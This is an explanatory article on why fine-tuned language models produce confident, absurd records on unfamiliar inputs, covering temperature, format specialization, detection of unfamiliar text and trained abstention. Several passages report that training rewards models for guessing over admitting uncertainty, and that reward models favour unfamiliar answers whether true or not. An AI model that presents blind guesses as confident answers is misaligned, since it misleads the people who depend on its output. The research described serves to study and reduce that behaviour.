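# Why fine-tuned language models answer confidently and absurdly on unfamiliar inputs, and why varying outputs make data extraction unreliable

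## How a language model turns a document into a record

Structured extraction converts free text into a record with fixed fields, such as a date, a place and a count. A formal description called a schema lists the fields and the values each may take. People can do this by hand, but a large language model can do it much faster. Such a model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers often adapt a general model to one extraction job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of that job.

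A fine-tuned model tends to keep producing records even when the input has nothing to do with its task, and it seldom signals that anything is wrong. It can also produce two different records when given the same document twice. Both faults limit how the results can be used, and both stem from how a model generates text and how training shapes that text.

### From press release to record

On 7 November 2011 the command of ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued a short press release about a raid. Afghan and coalition troops had gone to Argo district, in Badakhshan province, to look for a man who coordinated suicide attacks for the Haqqani network, an insurgent group. They killed a local man who did not obey their warnings, and they detained two suspected insurgents. A developer who had annotated a whole collection of these releases by hand used this one as the running example in a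 blog post, *How to think about creating a dataset for LLM finetuning evaluation* (2024), and set beside it the record a model should return. The record is in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. It has fourteen fields. One is a label for the event, and the other thirteen rest on the release like this:

| In the press release | In the record |
|---|---|
| Dateline of 7 November 2011 | `start_date`: 2011-11-07 |
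| Badakhshan province | `province`: badakhshan |
| Search for a Haqqani facilitator | `target_group`: haqqani |
| One man dead | `min_killed`: 1, `killq`: true |
| Two people detained | `min_captured`: 2, `captureq`: true |
| A death and detentions in one raid | `event_type`: captureandkill, `killcaptureraid`: true |
| Troops "engaged" the man | `noshotsfired`: false |
| Nothing about aircraft | `airstrike`: false |
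| Nothing about leaders killed or caught | `min_leaders_killed`: 0, `min_leaders_captured`: 0 |

Even here, the record contains information that the text doesn't. The release never gives the day of the raid, so the record uses the date in the dateline, although according to the blog post these releases mostly covered events of the same day or the day before. Three of the values are inferred from what the release doesn't mention.

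Software first cuts the release into tokens, which Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes as chunks of words. The model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, adds it to the text, and predicts again. It therefore writes the record from left to right as ordinary text, starting with an opening brace, a quotation mark, the name of a field, and a value. Each value becomes part of the input for everything after it, so a wrong event type near the top can lead the model to write counts below it that fit the wrong type.

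At every step the network computes a score, written z, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give the version with a temperature T, which divides every score before the conversion:

`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)`

Suppose the release had named Argo district but left out the province. When the model reaches the province field, it chooses among three candidates. For simplicity, each is a single token, and the scores are invented for this example.

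| Candidate | Score z | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badakhshan | 2 | 66.5% | 99.3% |
| Takhar | 1 | 24.5% | 0.7% |
| Baghlan | 0 | 9.0% | under 0.01% |

At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They sum to 11.11, and 7.39 / 11.11 gives the 66.5%. At T = 0.2 the scores become 10, 5 and 0, and their exponentials are about 22,026, 148 and 1, so the leading candidate's probability rises to about 99.3%.

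The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At T = 1, about one run in three writes the wrong province, and two runs agree on the province with a probability of 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090², or about 51%. At T = 0.2, they agree 98.7% of the time, but a record has many fields. If all fourteen were as uncertain as this one, and independent of each other, two runs would return identical records only about 83% of the time. Most fields are less uncertain than that, but the chance that two records differ still grows with the number of fields that can vary.

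At a temperature of zero, the program skips the random draw and always takes the most likely token. Jurafsky and Martin call this greedy decoding and note that the same model with the same context will then always generate the same string. On services that run models for many customers at once, the output can still vary, because rounding in the arithmetic can differ from one request to the next. Users cannot set the temperature on many recent models. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have no temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests.

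Where the temperature can be set, it changes how widely the choice spreads but not how the options rank. If Takhar had received the top score, a temperature of 0.2 would have put Takhar into 99% of the records. A probability taken from a model also depends partly on the temperature. The percentages in the two columns differ even though the scores, and whatever the model has learned about Argo district, are the same.

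### What fine-tuning changes

A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their chapter on later training, repeat an example from early work with GPT: the model received a request to translate "The small dog" into French and answered that the small dog crossed the road. Fine-tuning corrects this with pairs of inputs and wanted answers. The model as it stood before the fine-tuning under discussion is the base model. (The textbook uses the term more narrowly, for a model that has had no training beyond the initial prediction of text.)

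The training objective stays the same, and only the data changes, as a lecture on post-training from Georgia Tech puts it. The lecture gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

`L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)`

Here x is the input, for example an instruction and a press release, y_t is the token at position t in the correct answer, and y_<t is the tokens before it. Each token of the correct answer adds a penalty that shrinks as the token's probability rises. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.41 for a correct token at 66.5%, 1.41 for one at 24.5%, and 0.01 for one at 99%. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty, which raises the probability of the training answers. Since probabilities add up to one, the total probability of other continuations falls by the same amount.

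The sum includes only the penalties on the tokens of the training answers. Suppose every training document reports a raid and every answer is a record that starts with an opening brace. A model can bring the penalty on that first token close to zero by predicting a brace whatever the document contains. If someone later sends it a recipe, it is still likely to start with a brace and continue with the field names. Training never penalized this, because the training set contained no recipes. A developer can add unrelated documents paired with an empty record, and training will then raise the probability of the empty record as it would that of any other answer. But the developer has to think of doing this and guess which kinds of unrelated documents will turn up.

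General-purpose models have a related habit of guessing when they are uncertain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as many exams do. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or a blank scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, which is more than a blank. A test that compares each field with a hand-made record and counts the matches also rewards guessing, unless blank is the right answer for some of the documents.

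Fine-tuning can raise the probability a model assigns to some correct responses without improving its reasoning or its performance on new cases, according to the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which tracks how these probabilities change during fine-tuning.

### Two ways an input can be unlike the training data

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, distinguish two situations that are easily confused because "unfamiliar" can describe both. An input may look just like the fine-tuning examples but require knowledge that the base model lacks, in which case the model typically produces a plausible falsehood. Or the input may be a kind of request that the fine-tuning never contained, in which case the model typically produces nonsense. Kang and colleagues studied the first situation and use "unfamiliar"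 only for that. They found that answers drift towards a blind guess as questions become less familiar. The broader term "out-of-distribution" covers any input of a sort that was absent or rare in the training data in question.

The press releases include an example of each. The developer counted 23 incidents for which the text gave no province, so an annotator or a model had to infer it from something like the name of a village. Such a release is ordinary in form, but if the base model never learned where the village is, the fine-tuned model will still probably write down some Afghan province, correctly spelled and possibly wrong. The blog post also raises the possibility of a release about "someone's birthday party". That release would describe no raid, so any record of a raid made from it would be absurd. The developer hoped the model would return an error code or a blank response, and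 planned to test whether it did.

These failures need different checks. Catching the wrong province takes a map or a list of villages. Anyone who compares the birthday release with its record will see that the record is absurd, but in an automated pipeline often nobody does, and a program that checks only the record will find a valid date, a valid province and whole numbers in the right places. The two kinds of unlikeness can also occur together, since a foreign document can be full of names that weren't in the base model's training data, so each cause only typically produces the result paired with it here.

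### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Consistency is how often repeated runs on the same input give the same output, right or wrong. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A well-calibrated model gets about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence right. The model can state its confidence in words, or a program can compute it from token probabilities.

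Imagine three extractors that each fill in the province for 100 press releases, do so twice, and attach the same confidence to every answer.

| Extractor | Right, in each run | Same answer in both runs | Stated confidence | Strong in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 62 | 99% | accuracy |
| B | 10 | 100 | 95% | consistency |
| C | 40 | 30 | 40% | calibration |

Extractor B could be a model that copies "Kabul" from the dateline every time, so repeating its runs would reveal nothing suspicious. Extractor C is wrong more often than right, and its answers change constantly between runs, but its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so a user would know to check everything.

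Consistency is not fully independent of accuracy, because very high accuracy guarantees high consistency. If a field has one right value and each of two runs gets a fraction a of the documents right, the runs must agree on at least 2a − 1 of the documents. That is 60% when a is 80%, and 98% when a is 99%. Even perfect consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since both runs can give the same wrong value.

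Definitions of consistency also differ. Rabanser and colleagues consider only whether each run succeeds or fails. For each task, they take the success rate p over repeated runs and compute (2p − 1)², then average the results across tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, and four in five score 0.36. Five failures also score 1, even if the five wrong answers are all different, which someone comparing records with each other would consider inconsistent.

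The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) credits to Guo and colleagues (2017). One sorts n answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

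`ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|`

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95% and gets 45 right, then gives 40 answers with an average confidence of 60% and gets 28 right. Its accuracy is 75% on the confident answers, 0.20 below its average confidence, and 70% on the hesitant ones, 0.10 above. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16, where 0 would be perfect.

If the same 100 answers are put into a single group, accuracy is 73%, average confidence is 81%, and the ECE drops to 0.08, because overconfidence in one part of the data offsets underconfidence in another. ECE figures are therefore hard to compare between studies that group answers differently. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns* addresses this by using the largest number of groups for which accuracy still rises from each group to the next.

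When accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence is enough to produce a low ECE, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes. An extractor that is right 97% of the time and always reports 99% confidence has an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence doesn't help find the three bad records in a hundred. Its scores lack discrimination, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines as whether a score separates successful cases from unsuccessful ones. Discrimination may matter more than calibration for anyone deciding which records a person should check.

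Rabanser and colleagues measured these properties in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, using tools to carry out 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times and rated their own confidence at the end. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models, but consistency had improved little, even though the researchers set temperature to zero wherever they could. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach the same task.

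## Models tuned on one task that treat every input as that task

Fine-tuning on a single task can make a model give that task's answers to every request, even when the prompt contains a worked example of a different task. *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters. The model was fine-tuned on Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), a dataset of sentence pairs where it has to answer "True" if the first sentence implies the second and "False" if it doesn't.

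They then gave the tuned model other tasks, with one worked example in each prompt. One task was to summarize a news article about the racing driver Lewis Hamilton in a single sentence. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote a summary saying that Hamilton had won the British Grand Prix, which was the wrong race. After fine-tuning, it wrote "True".

This answer was typical. After 300 training steps, the model answered "True" or "False" to 90% of questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of the sentences it was asked to translate from English into German. Each step adjusted the model's internal numbers once, using a batch of 64 examples. RTE has only 2,490 training examples, so the model went through the whole set nearly eight times in 300 steps.

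The program generated these answers by searching for the most likely output, keeping the four best partial answers at each step. It did not sample randomly, so a lower temperature would not have helped.

The tuned model could still do tasks that shared RTE's format. On CommitmentBank (CB), another dataset about what a text implies, accuracy rose from 46% to 73%. A developer who tested the model only on closely related tasks would have seen an improvement.

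Wang and colleagues call the effect format specialization, where format means whatever the training answers have in common, including language, length, punctuation and capitalization. When they tuned the same model on English-to-French translation, it responded in French when asked for a German translation, and it also summarized an English how-to article in French. When asked where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, it repeated the question, gave the right city, and kept repeating questions and answers.

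### Why the format comes first

The penalty described earlier, which falls as the correct answer becomes more probable, explains why a model picks up the format so quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the untuned model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 0.1% each, because many other continuations are possible. Its average penalty is then 6.9. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two words, without looking at the sentences, has a penalty of 0.69. Learning the format therefore removes 90% of the penalty, and learning to judge the sentences can remove only the remaining 10%.

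Wang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the labels. They kept the sentence pairs but reassigned the answers at random, so the only thing left to learn was that the answer is "True" or "False". They then compared the gradients from the real and the shuffled data. A gradient lists, for each of the model's internal numbers, the direction and relative size of the change that would reduce the penalty fastest. The similarity of two gradients g and h is the cosine of the angle between them:

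`cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (|g| × |h|)`

A similarity of 1 means that training on either dataset changes the model in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. At the start of fine-tuning the similarity was close to 1, so the model was learning almost nothing from the real labels that it would not have learned from random ones. After 400 steps the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. By then nearly all the model's answers to other tasks were "True" or "False".

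The model may still have its old abilities at that point. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language whose rules they knew completely, then fine-tuned them on texts that used only half of the rules. The models soon almost stopped using the other half in their output. Yet they could still interpret input that used those rules, and the internal representations behind this ability began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training. A model that had learned two languages and was then trained further on one showed a similar pattern. If mT5 behaves the same way, the model that answered "True" could still have had most of what it needed to write a summary.

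### Learning the format outside the model

Since the format comes first, Wang and colleagues gave it somewhere else to go. Their method, ProMoT, has two stages:

1. They freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, a series of 100 vectors that the program places in front of every input. The vectors take the place of tokens but don't have to correspond to any words. This stage lasts up to 5,000 steps.
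2. They freeze the soft prompt and train the model itself for up to 1,000 steps, with the prompt still attached. The prompt already steers the model towards "True" and "False", so most of the remaining penalty comes from misjudged sentences.

Afterwards the user attaches the soft prompt for RTE questions and leaves it off for everything else. The table shows results with one worked example in the prompt for every task except RTE. The scales differ between tasks, but higher is always better.

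| Task | Before tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Two-stage tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, the training task | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| CB, a related task | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| News summaries | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| English to German | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Two-stage tuning recovered all of the lost quiz score and half of the lost translation score. The resulting model's summary of the Hamilton article named the right race, perhaps because practice with entailment had taught the model to stick to the text.

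The order of the stages is essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, the TriviaQA score was 0.75. When they used a random soft prompt that they never trained, it was 0.83. When they instead added a worked example in ordinary language to every training input, with no soft prompt, it was 0.03.

To use this method in a document pipeline, someone still has to decide which documents get the soft prompt. If a program attaches it to every incoming document, the prompt also pushes the model towards the training format on documents from other tasks. Wang and colleagues removed the prompt by hand because they knew which task each input belonged to.

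### The same effect in newer models

The mT5 experiments are from 2022 and used a model with no general training in following instructions. Later work finds the same kind of damage in newer models, but how severe it is depends on the training task and on how much of the model changes.

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, a model with one billion parameters, on one task at a time. Versions tuned on classification, where the answer is one of a few labels, scored on average 61.4% below their untuned counterparts on writing tasks such as summaries. Versions tuned on writing tasks did as well at classification as before. Llama3-8B, a larger model, showed the same pattern. The lack of decline in classification is weaker evidence, because the untuned models were only guessing at it and had little accuracy to lose. A record with fixed fields is closer to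 a label than to a summary, so tuning for extraction may do the kind of damage that tuning for classification did, but Sun and Dredze did not test this.

*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, November 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the mT5 experiment. It trained each of three small assistant models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) on 9,600 questions and answers about engineering documents, and separately on as many about biomedical articles. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' replies to general requests averaged about 340.

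In one test, the original SmolLM3 was told to write a letter, all in lower case, urging a friend to vote, and it wrote 155 words. After training on the biomedical questions, it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the median reply of the three models shrank from 190 words to 20, and their accuracy fell by 45 percentage points on average.

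A one-line letter is less absurd than "True" because it is on the subject. But the training answers were also far more varied than two labels, so the comparison doesn't prove that newer models resist the effect better.

Accuracy dropped by 28 to 36 points on three other tests that require a written answer, covering mathematics, reasoning and programming. The damage barely showed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where accuracy dropped by 0.4 points. Shi and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the listed options, so the model never had to write anything. These results fit the idea that fine-tuning quickly changes what a model writes but leaves most of its knowledge in place.

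Many developers now use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead of changing the whole model. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

`output = W x + B A x`

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A and B together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. This smaller change also did less damage in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. The average score across the five general tests fell by 28.1 points with full fine-tuning and 13.7 with LoRA. But the models also learned less with LoRA. Their score on the new facts rose by 5.1 points, compared with 15.2 with full fine-tuning.

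Very small adapters may do almost no damage. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that LoRA training on narrow tasks had little to no effect on MMLU, school mathematics problems or the prediction of ordinary text. In one task, about months, the adapters changed a single layer of an eight-billion-parameter model and had between 55,000 and 442,000 trainable parameters. Whether a model keeps its other abilities therefore depends on more than whether it was trained with LoRA. LoRA also worked much worse than the soft prompt in the first stage of ProMoT. When Wang and colleagues trained on English-to-French translation, the best TriviaQA score with LoRA was 5.2, compared with 13.6 with the soft prompt.

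Shi and colleagues had more success with replay. Before fine-tuning, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions. During fine-tuning the model learns the new facts and is also penalized for drifting away from the original on those saved answers:

`L = L_facts + 0.25 × L_replay`

The second term compares the two models' next-token probabilities at every position in the saved answers, and it is zero where they agree. With replay, scores on the general tests fell by an average of only 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

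The choice of text for this comparison mattered a lot. When Shi and colleagues applied the same penalty to the short factual answers, accuracy on IFEval still fell by 43 points. It fell by 14 points with text the model had generated without any instruction, and by 3 points with the model's own answers to general instructions. However, the five tests resemble the replayed instructions, so they reveal little about inputs unlike both the training questions and the replay set. All three models are also small, with about four billion parameters each.

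### A mathematics model and a question about power plants

Replay and two-stage tuning help a model do other tasks. An extraction pipeline often has no other task for the model and instead needs a warning when a document doesn't belong.

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a warning in the probabilities of the tuned model and its base model. One example is MetaMath-7B, a version of Llama 2 fully fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Given a school problem about selling duck eggs, it worked through the subtractions and correctly answered 18 dollars a day.

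Zhang and colleagues also asked MetaMath whether there are nuclear power plants in the US. The model replied that 30 states have them, which already answered the question. It then divided 30 by 50 to get 60%, took 60% of 50 to get back to 30, and concluded that the country has 30 nuclear power plants. It ended with "The answer is: 30", in the same form as its answer about the eggs, and nothing in the wording marks this answer as less reliable than that one. When asked who had offered a man named Issac his daughter, the model repeated over and over that Issac's daughter is not Issac's mother.

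### Comparing the tuned model with its base

The detector divides the probability that the base model gives to a text x by the probability that the tuned model gives to the same text:

`S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)`

Fine-tuning makes texts like the training examples more probable, so their S should be low. Other texts become only slightly more probable, or less probable, so their S is higher. The program flags any text whose S is above a chosen threshold.

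The probability of a text, also called its likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Every further token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so long texts have tiny likelihoods whatever they are about. The tuned model's likelihood alone is therefore an unreliable way to flag unfamiliar texts.

In the following example, which uses invented figures, a model tuned on long posts from internet discussion groups receives another such post (home text) and a sentence from a film review (foreign text). The likelihoods are too small to write out, so the table gives their natural logarithms, which makes S a subtraction.

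| Text | Tokens | ln p_base | ln p_tuned | ln S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion post (home) | 300 | −750 | −600 | −150 |
| Review sentence (foreign) | 20 | −80 | −90 | +10 |

Both models give the short foreign sentence a far higher likelihood than the long home post, so a detector based on likelihood alone would flag the home post. The ratio compares two probabilities of the same text, so length no longer decides the ranking, and the review sentence correctly ranks as more foreign.

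Zhang and colleagues use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a score separates the two kinds of text. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen foreign text gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen home text. Suppose two foreign texts score 10 and −20, and three home texts score −5, −90 and −150. The foreign text scores higher in five of the six possible foreign-home pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, random scores give about 0.5, and a detector that always scores the home text higher has an AUROC of 0.

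One test used Llama 2 7B tuned on posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection, with film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as foreign text. Likelihood alone ranked the review sentence as more suspicious than the discussion post in only 8 of every 1,000 pairs, an AUROC of 0.008. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000.

Reversing the likelihood score would give an AUROC of 0.992 here, but it would make detection worse when the foreign text is full film reviews from IMDB, which are much longer than the SST-2 sentences. On those reviews, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.755, which reversing would lower to 0.245. A developer who doesn't know what inputs will turn up therefore can't know whether to reverse the score. The ratio reached 1.000 on the IMDB reviews as well.

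To compute the ratio, a developer needs the probability that each of the two models gives to every token of the text. People who have tuned an open model themselves usually have access to these probabilities already, and the method needs no further training. Customers of a service that returns only text can't use it.

### Where the ratio weakens

The perfect scores come from an easy test. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) had used the same pairs of datasets with RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model. Its method flagged texts whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that a network computes to represent texts) were far from those of the home texts. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa also had an AUROC of 1.000 on the discussion posts and review sentences. Fine-tuning lowered this to about 0.98, because a tuned model tends to place foreign texts between the categories it has learned.

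Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested untuned LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on two kinds of shift. A far shift is a change of domain, for example from film reviews to general knowledge questions. A near shift stays within one domain but moves to a category absent from training, for example from requests for a bank transfer to questions about an account balance. Using distances between embeddings, they detected far shifts with an AUROC of at least 0.99 and near shifts with 0.89 to 0.98.

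Liu and colleagues also tested whether the probability of the most likely category could serve as a warning sign of unfamiliar input. With discussion posts as the familiar text, its AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.62, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Extracted fields also have confidence scores, and a later section covers how they behave on unfamiliar documents.

The ratio has similar trouble with near shifts. On CLINC150, a collection of short requests to a digital assistant, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.917 for the 7B model, meaning the ratio put about one pair in twelve in the wrong order. An older method reached 0.982 but also used the category labels of the home texts. On two other collections of requests, the ratio scored above 0.99.

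Text that isn't ordinary language causes a different problem, because the ratio depends on the base model representing foreign text well. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings to get past filters, and the base model also assigns these low probability. On spam messages, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.960 for likelihood alone. Scanned documents full of recognition errors might cause similar trouble, although Zhang and colleagues did not test any.

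The ratio did worst on short questions. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the question alone, MetaMath-7B's AUROC was 0.13 for telling competition mathematics problems from yes-or-no questions, and 0.05 for telling school mathematics problems from the same questions. They attribute this to questions being brief and uninformative, but an uninformative score would give an AUROC of about 0.5. These results are far below that, so the ratio systematically ranked the mathematics questions as more foreign than the yes-or-no questions.

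Their solution is to let the tuned model answer first and then include the answer in the test, since a foreign question tends to produce a strange answer. They compared several versions, two of which matter here. One computes the ratio for the answer as a text on its own, and the other for the answer given the question:

`S_a = p_base(a) / p_tuned(a)`

`S_a|q = p_base(a | q) / p_tuned(a | q)`

| Tuned model and home questions | Foreign questions | Question alone | Answer alone | Answer given question |
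|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B, competition mathematics | BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| MetaMath-7B, competition mathematics | PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| law-chat-7B, legal questions | BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| law-chat-7B, legal questions | PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

Zhang and colleagues favour the answer-alone version, which is safer because the version that works best for the mathematics model fails completely for the legal one. But 0.61 is not far from chance, and a developer would have to collect foreign questions to learn which version suits a particular model. With a long document, the developer can apply the ratio to the document itself, so this weakness matters less for extraction than for answering questions.

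All of these ratio tests used Llama 2 or Mistral 7B, both from 2023. A 2026 survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, still lists the ratio among methods for detecting foreign inputs. It also lists detectors that use the LoRA matrices directly and so don't need the base model's probabilities.

In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built such a detector for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model they had tuned with LoRA on medical exam questions. They recorded the vector that the LoRA matrix A produces for each training question, grouped the vectors into clusters, and drew a box around each cluster from the lowest to the highest value in every dimension. The detector flags a new question if its vector falls outside all the boxes. To avoid flagging familiar questions that are worded differently, they widened the boxes and trained the model to give a question and its paraphrase similar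 vectors.

They set the boxes so that about 95% of medical questions would pass. The detector rejected 95% of questions about law and 84% about computer science, but only 58% about biology and 55% about anatomy. Anatomy is part of medicine, so whether a medical model should reject those questions depends on what it is for. An older method based on distances did about as well on law but rejected only 25% of anatomy questions. Each subject had only 100 questions, and Wu and colleagues have not yet tried larger models.

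The detector also rejected 3% of reworded medical questions, so false warnings can outnumber correct ones when foreign inputs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 questions are about law and the rest are medical, at these rates it would flag 95 legal questions and 297 medical ones, and about three out of four warnings would be false.

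## Blind guesses on questions the model has no knowledge of

A press release can look exactly like the training examples and still name a village the model knows nothing about. A detector of text unlike the training data probably won't flag it. Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's answer in such cases depends on the fine-tuning examples that required knowledge the base model didn't have.

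### The best answer that ignores the question

For a familiar training example, the base model already has a useful link between question and answer, and fine-tuning can build on it. For an unfamiliar example it has no such link. It can still lower its penalty by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to be. Kang and colleagues call the best answer of this kind an intelligent "blind guess":

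`P_unf(y) = argmin_P Σ_i L(P(y), s_i)`

The sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples. L is the penalty, s_i is the training signal for example i (here the correct answer), and P is a single set of probabilities used for every question. The formula gives the P with the lowest total penalty. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns this P during fine-tuning and falls back on it as its guess when a new question is unfamiliar.

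Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes blind guesses least when their probabilities match the frequencies of the training answers. Suppose 100 training releases name villages that the base model has no knowledge of, and the correct province is Kandahar for 70 of them, Helmand for 20 and Badakhshan for 10. The best blind guess for each village then gives Kandahar a probability of 70%, Helmand 20% and Badakhshan 10%.

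| Kandahar / Helmand / Badakhshan | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 1.10 |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 0.80 |
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 1.40 |

At a temperature of zero, a model that has learned the middle row will output "Kandahar" for every unknown village, so repeated runs will agree perfectly. At a temperature of 1, two runs will agree only 54% of the time, even though the model has equally little information about the village at both temperatures.

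Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, where each question has four possible answers, A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. They then fine-tuned two models. For both models, the correct answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. The answers to the unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly for the first model, but were half B and half C for the second.

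Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards 25% for each letter. The second moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C, even when the correct answer was A or D. The models' fine-tuning data differed only in the unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have caused the difference.

### Where to put "I don't know"

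If the model falls back on the answers to its unfamiliar examples, a developer can choose what it falls back on. Kang and colleagues tried this with TriviaQA. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. Then they fine-tuned three models:

| Training answers | Behaviour as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
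| Correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of random questions | No change in how often it answers "I don't know" |

"I don't know" appeared equally often in the second and third models' training data. In the second model's data, it appeared only with questions that the base model usually got wrong, so any internal signal of how familiar a question was helped the model predict the phrase. In the third model's data, nothing about a question predicted the phrase, so the model could learn only how common it was.

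If a developer blanks out the province in a random tenth of the training records, the model will probably learn to leave about a tenth of provinces blank, including some that appear explicitly in the release.

### Rewards for guessing and for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. The blind guess is then whatever earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues added a fifth option to MMLU, E, for abstaining. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. With four options, a blind guess earns on average:

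`0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75`

Abstaining earned −3 in one version of the experiment, which made it worse than guessing, and 0 in the other, which made it better. As questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly guessed at random and the second increasingly abstained. Both had started from a model trained to abstain half the time, so the −3 reward had taught the first model to stop abstaining on questions it couldn't answer.

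These rewards also determine how sure a model should be before it answers. An answer with probability p of being right earns 5p − 3 on average. If abstaining earns a, answering earns more on average only when p is above (a + 3)/5. This threshold is 60% when a is 0, 40% when a is −1, and zero when a is −3. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that adjusting the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

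Longer texts are harder, because a model writing a biography may need to leave out only one doubtful detail. Reinforcement learning can reward each true fact and penalize each false one, but checking every fact is slow. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the reward. Reward models make blind guesses too. When all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training data were correct answers, it gave high rewards to unfamiliar answers whether or not they were true.

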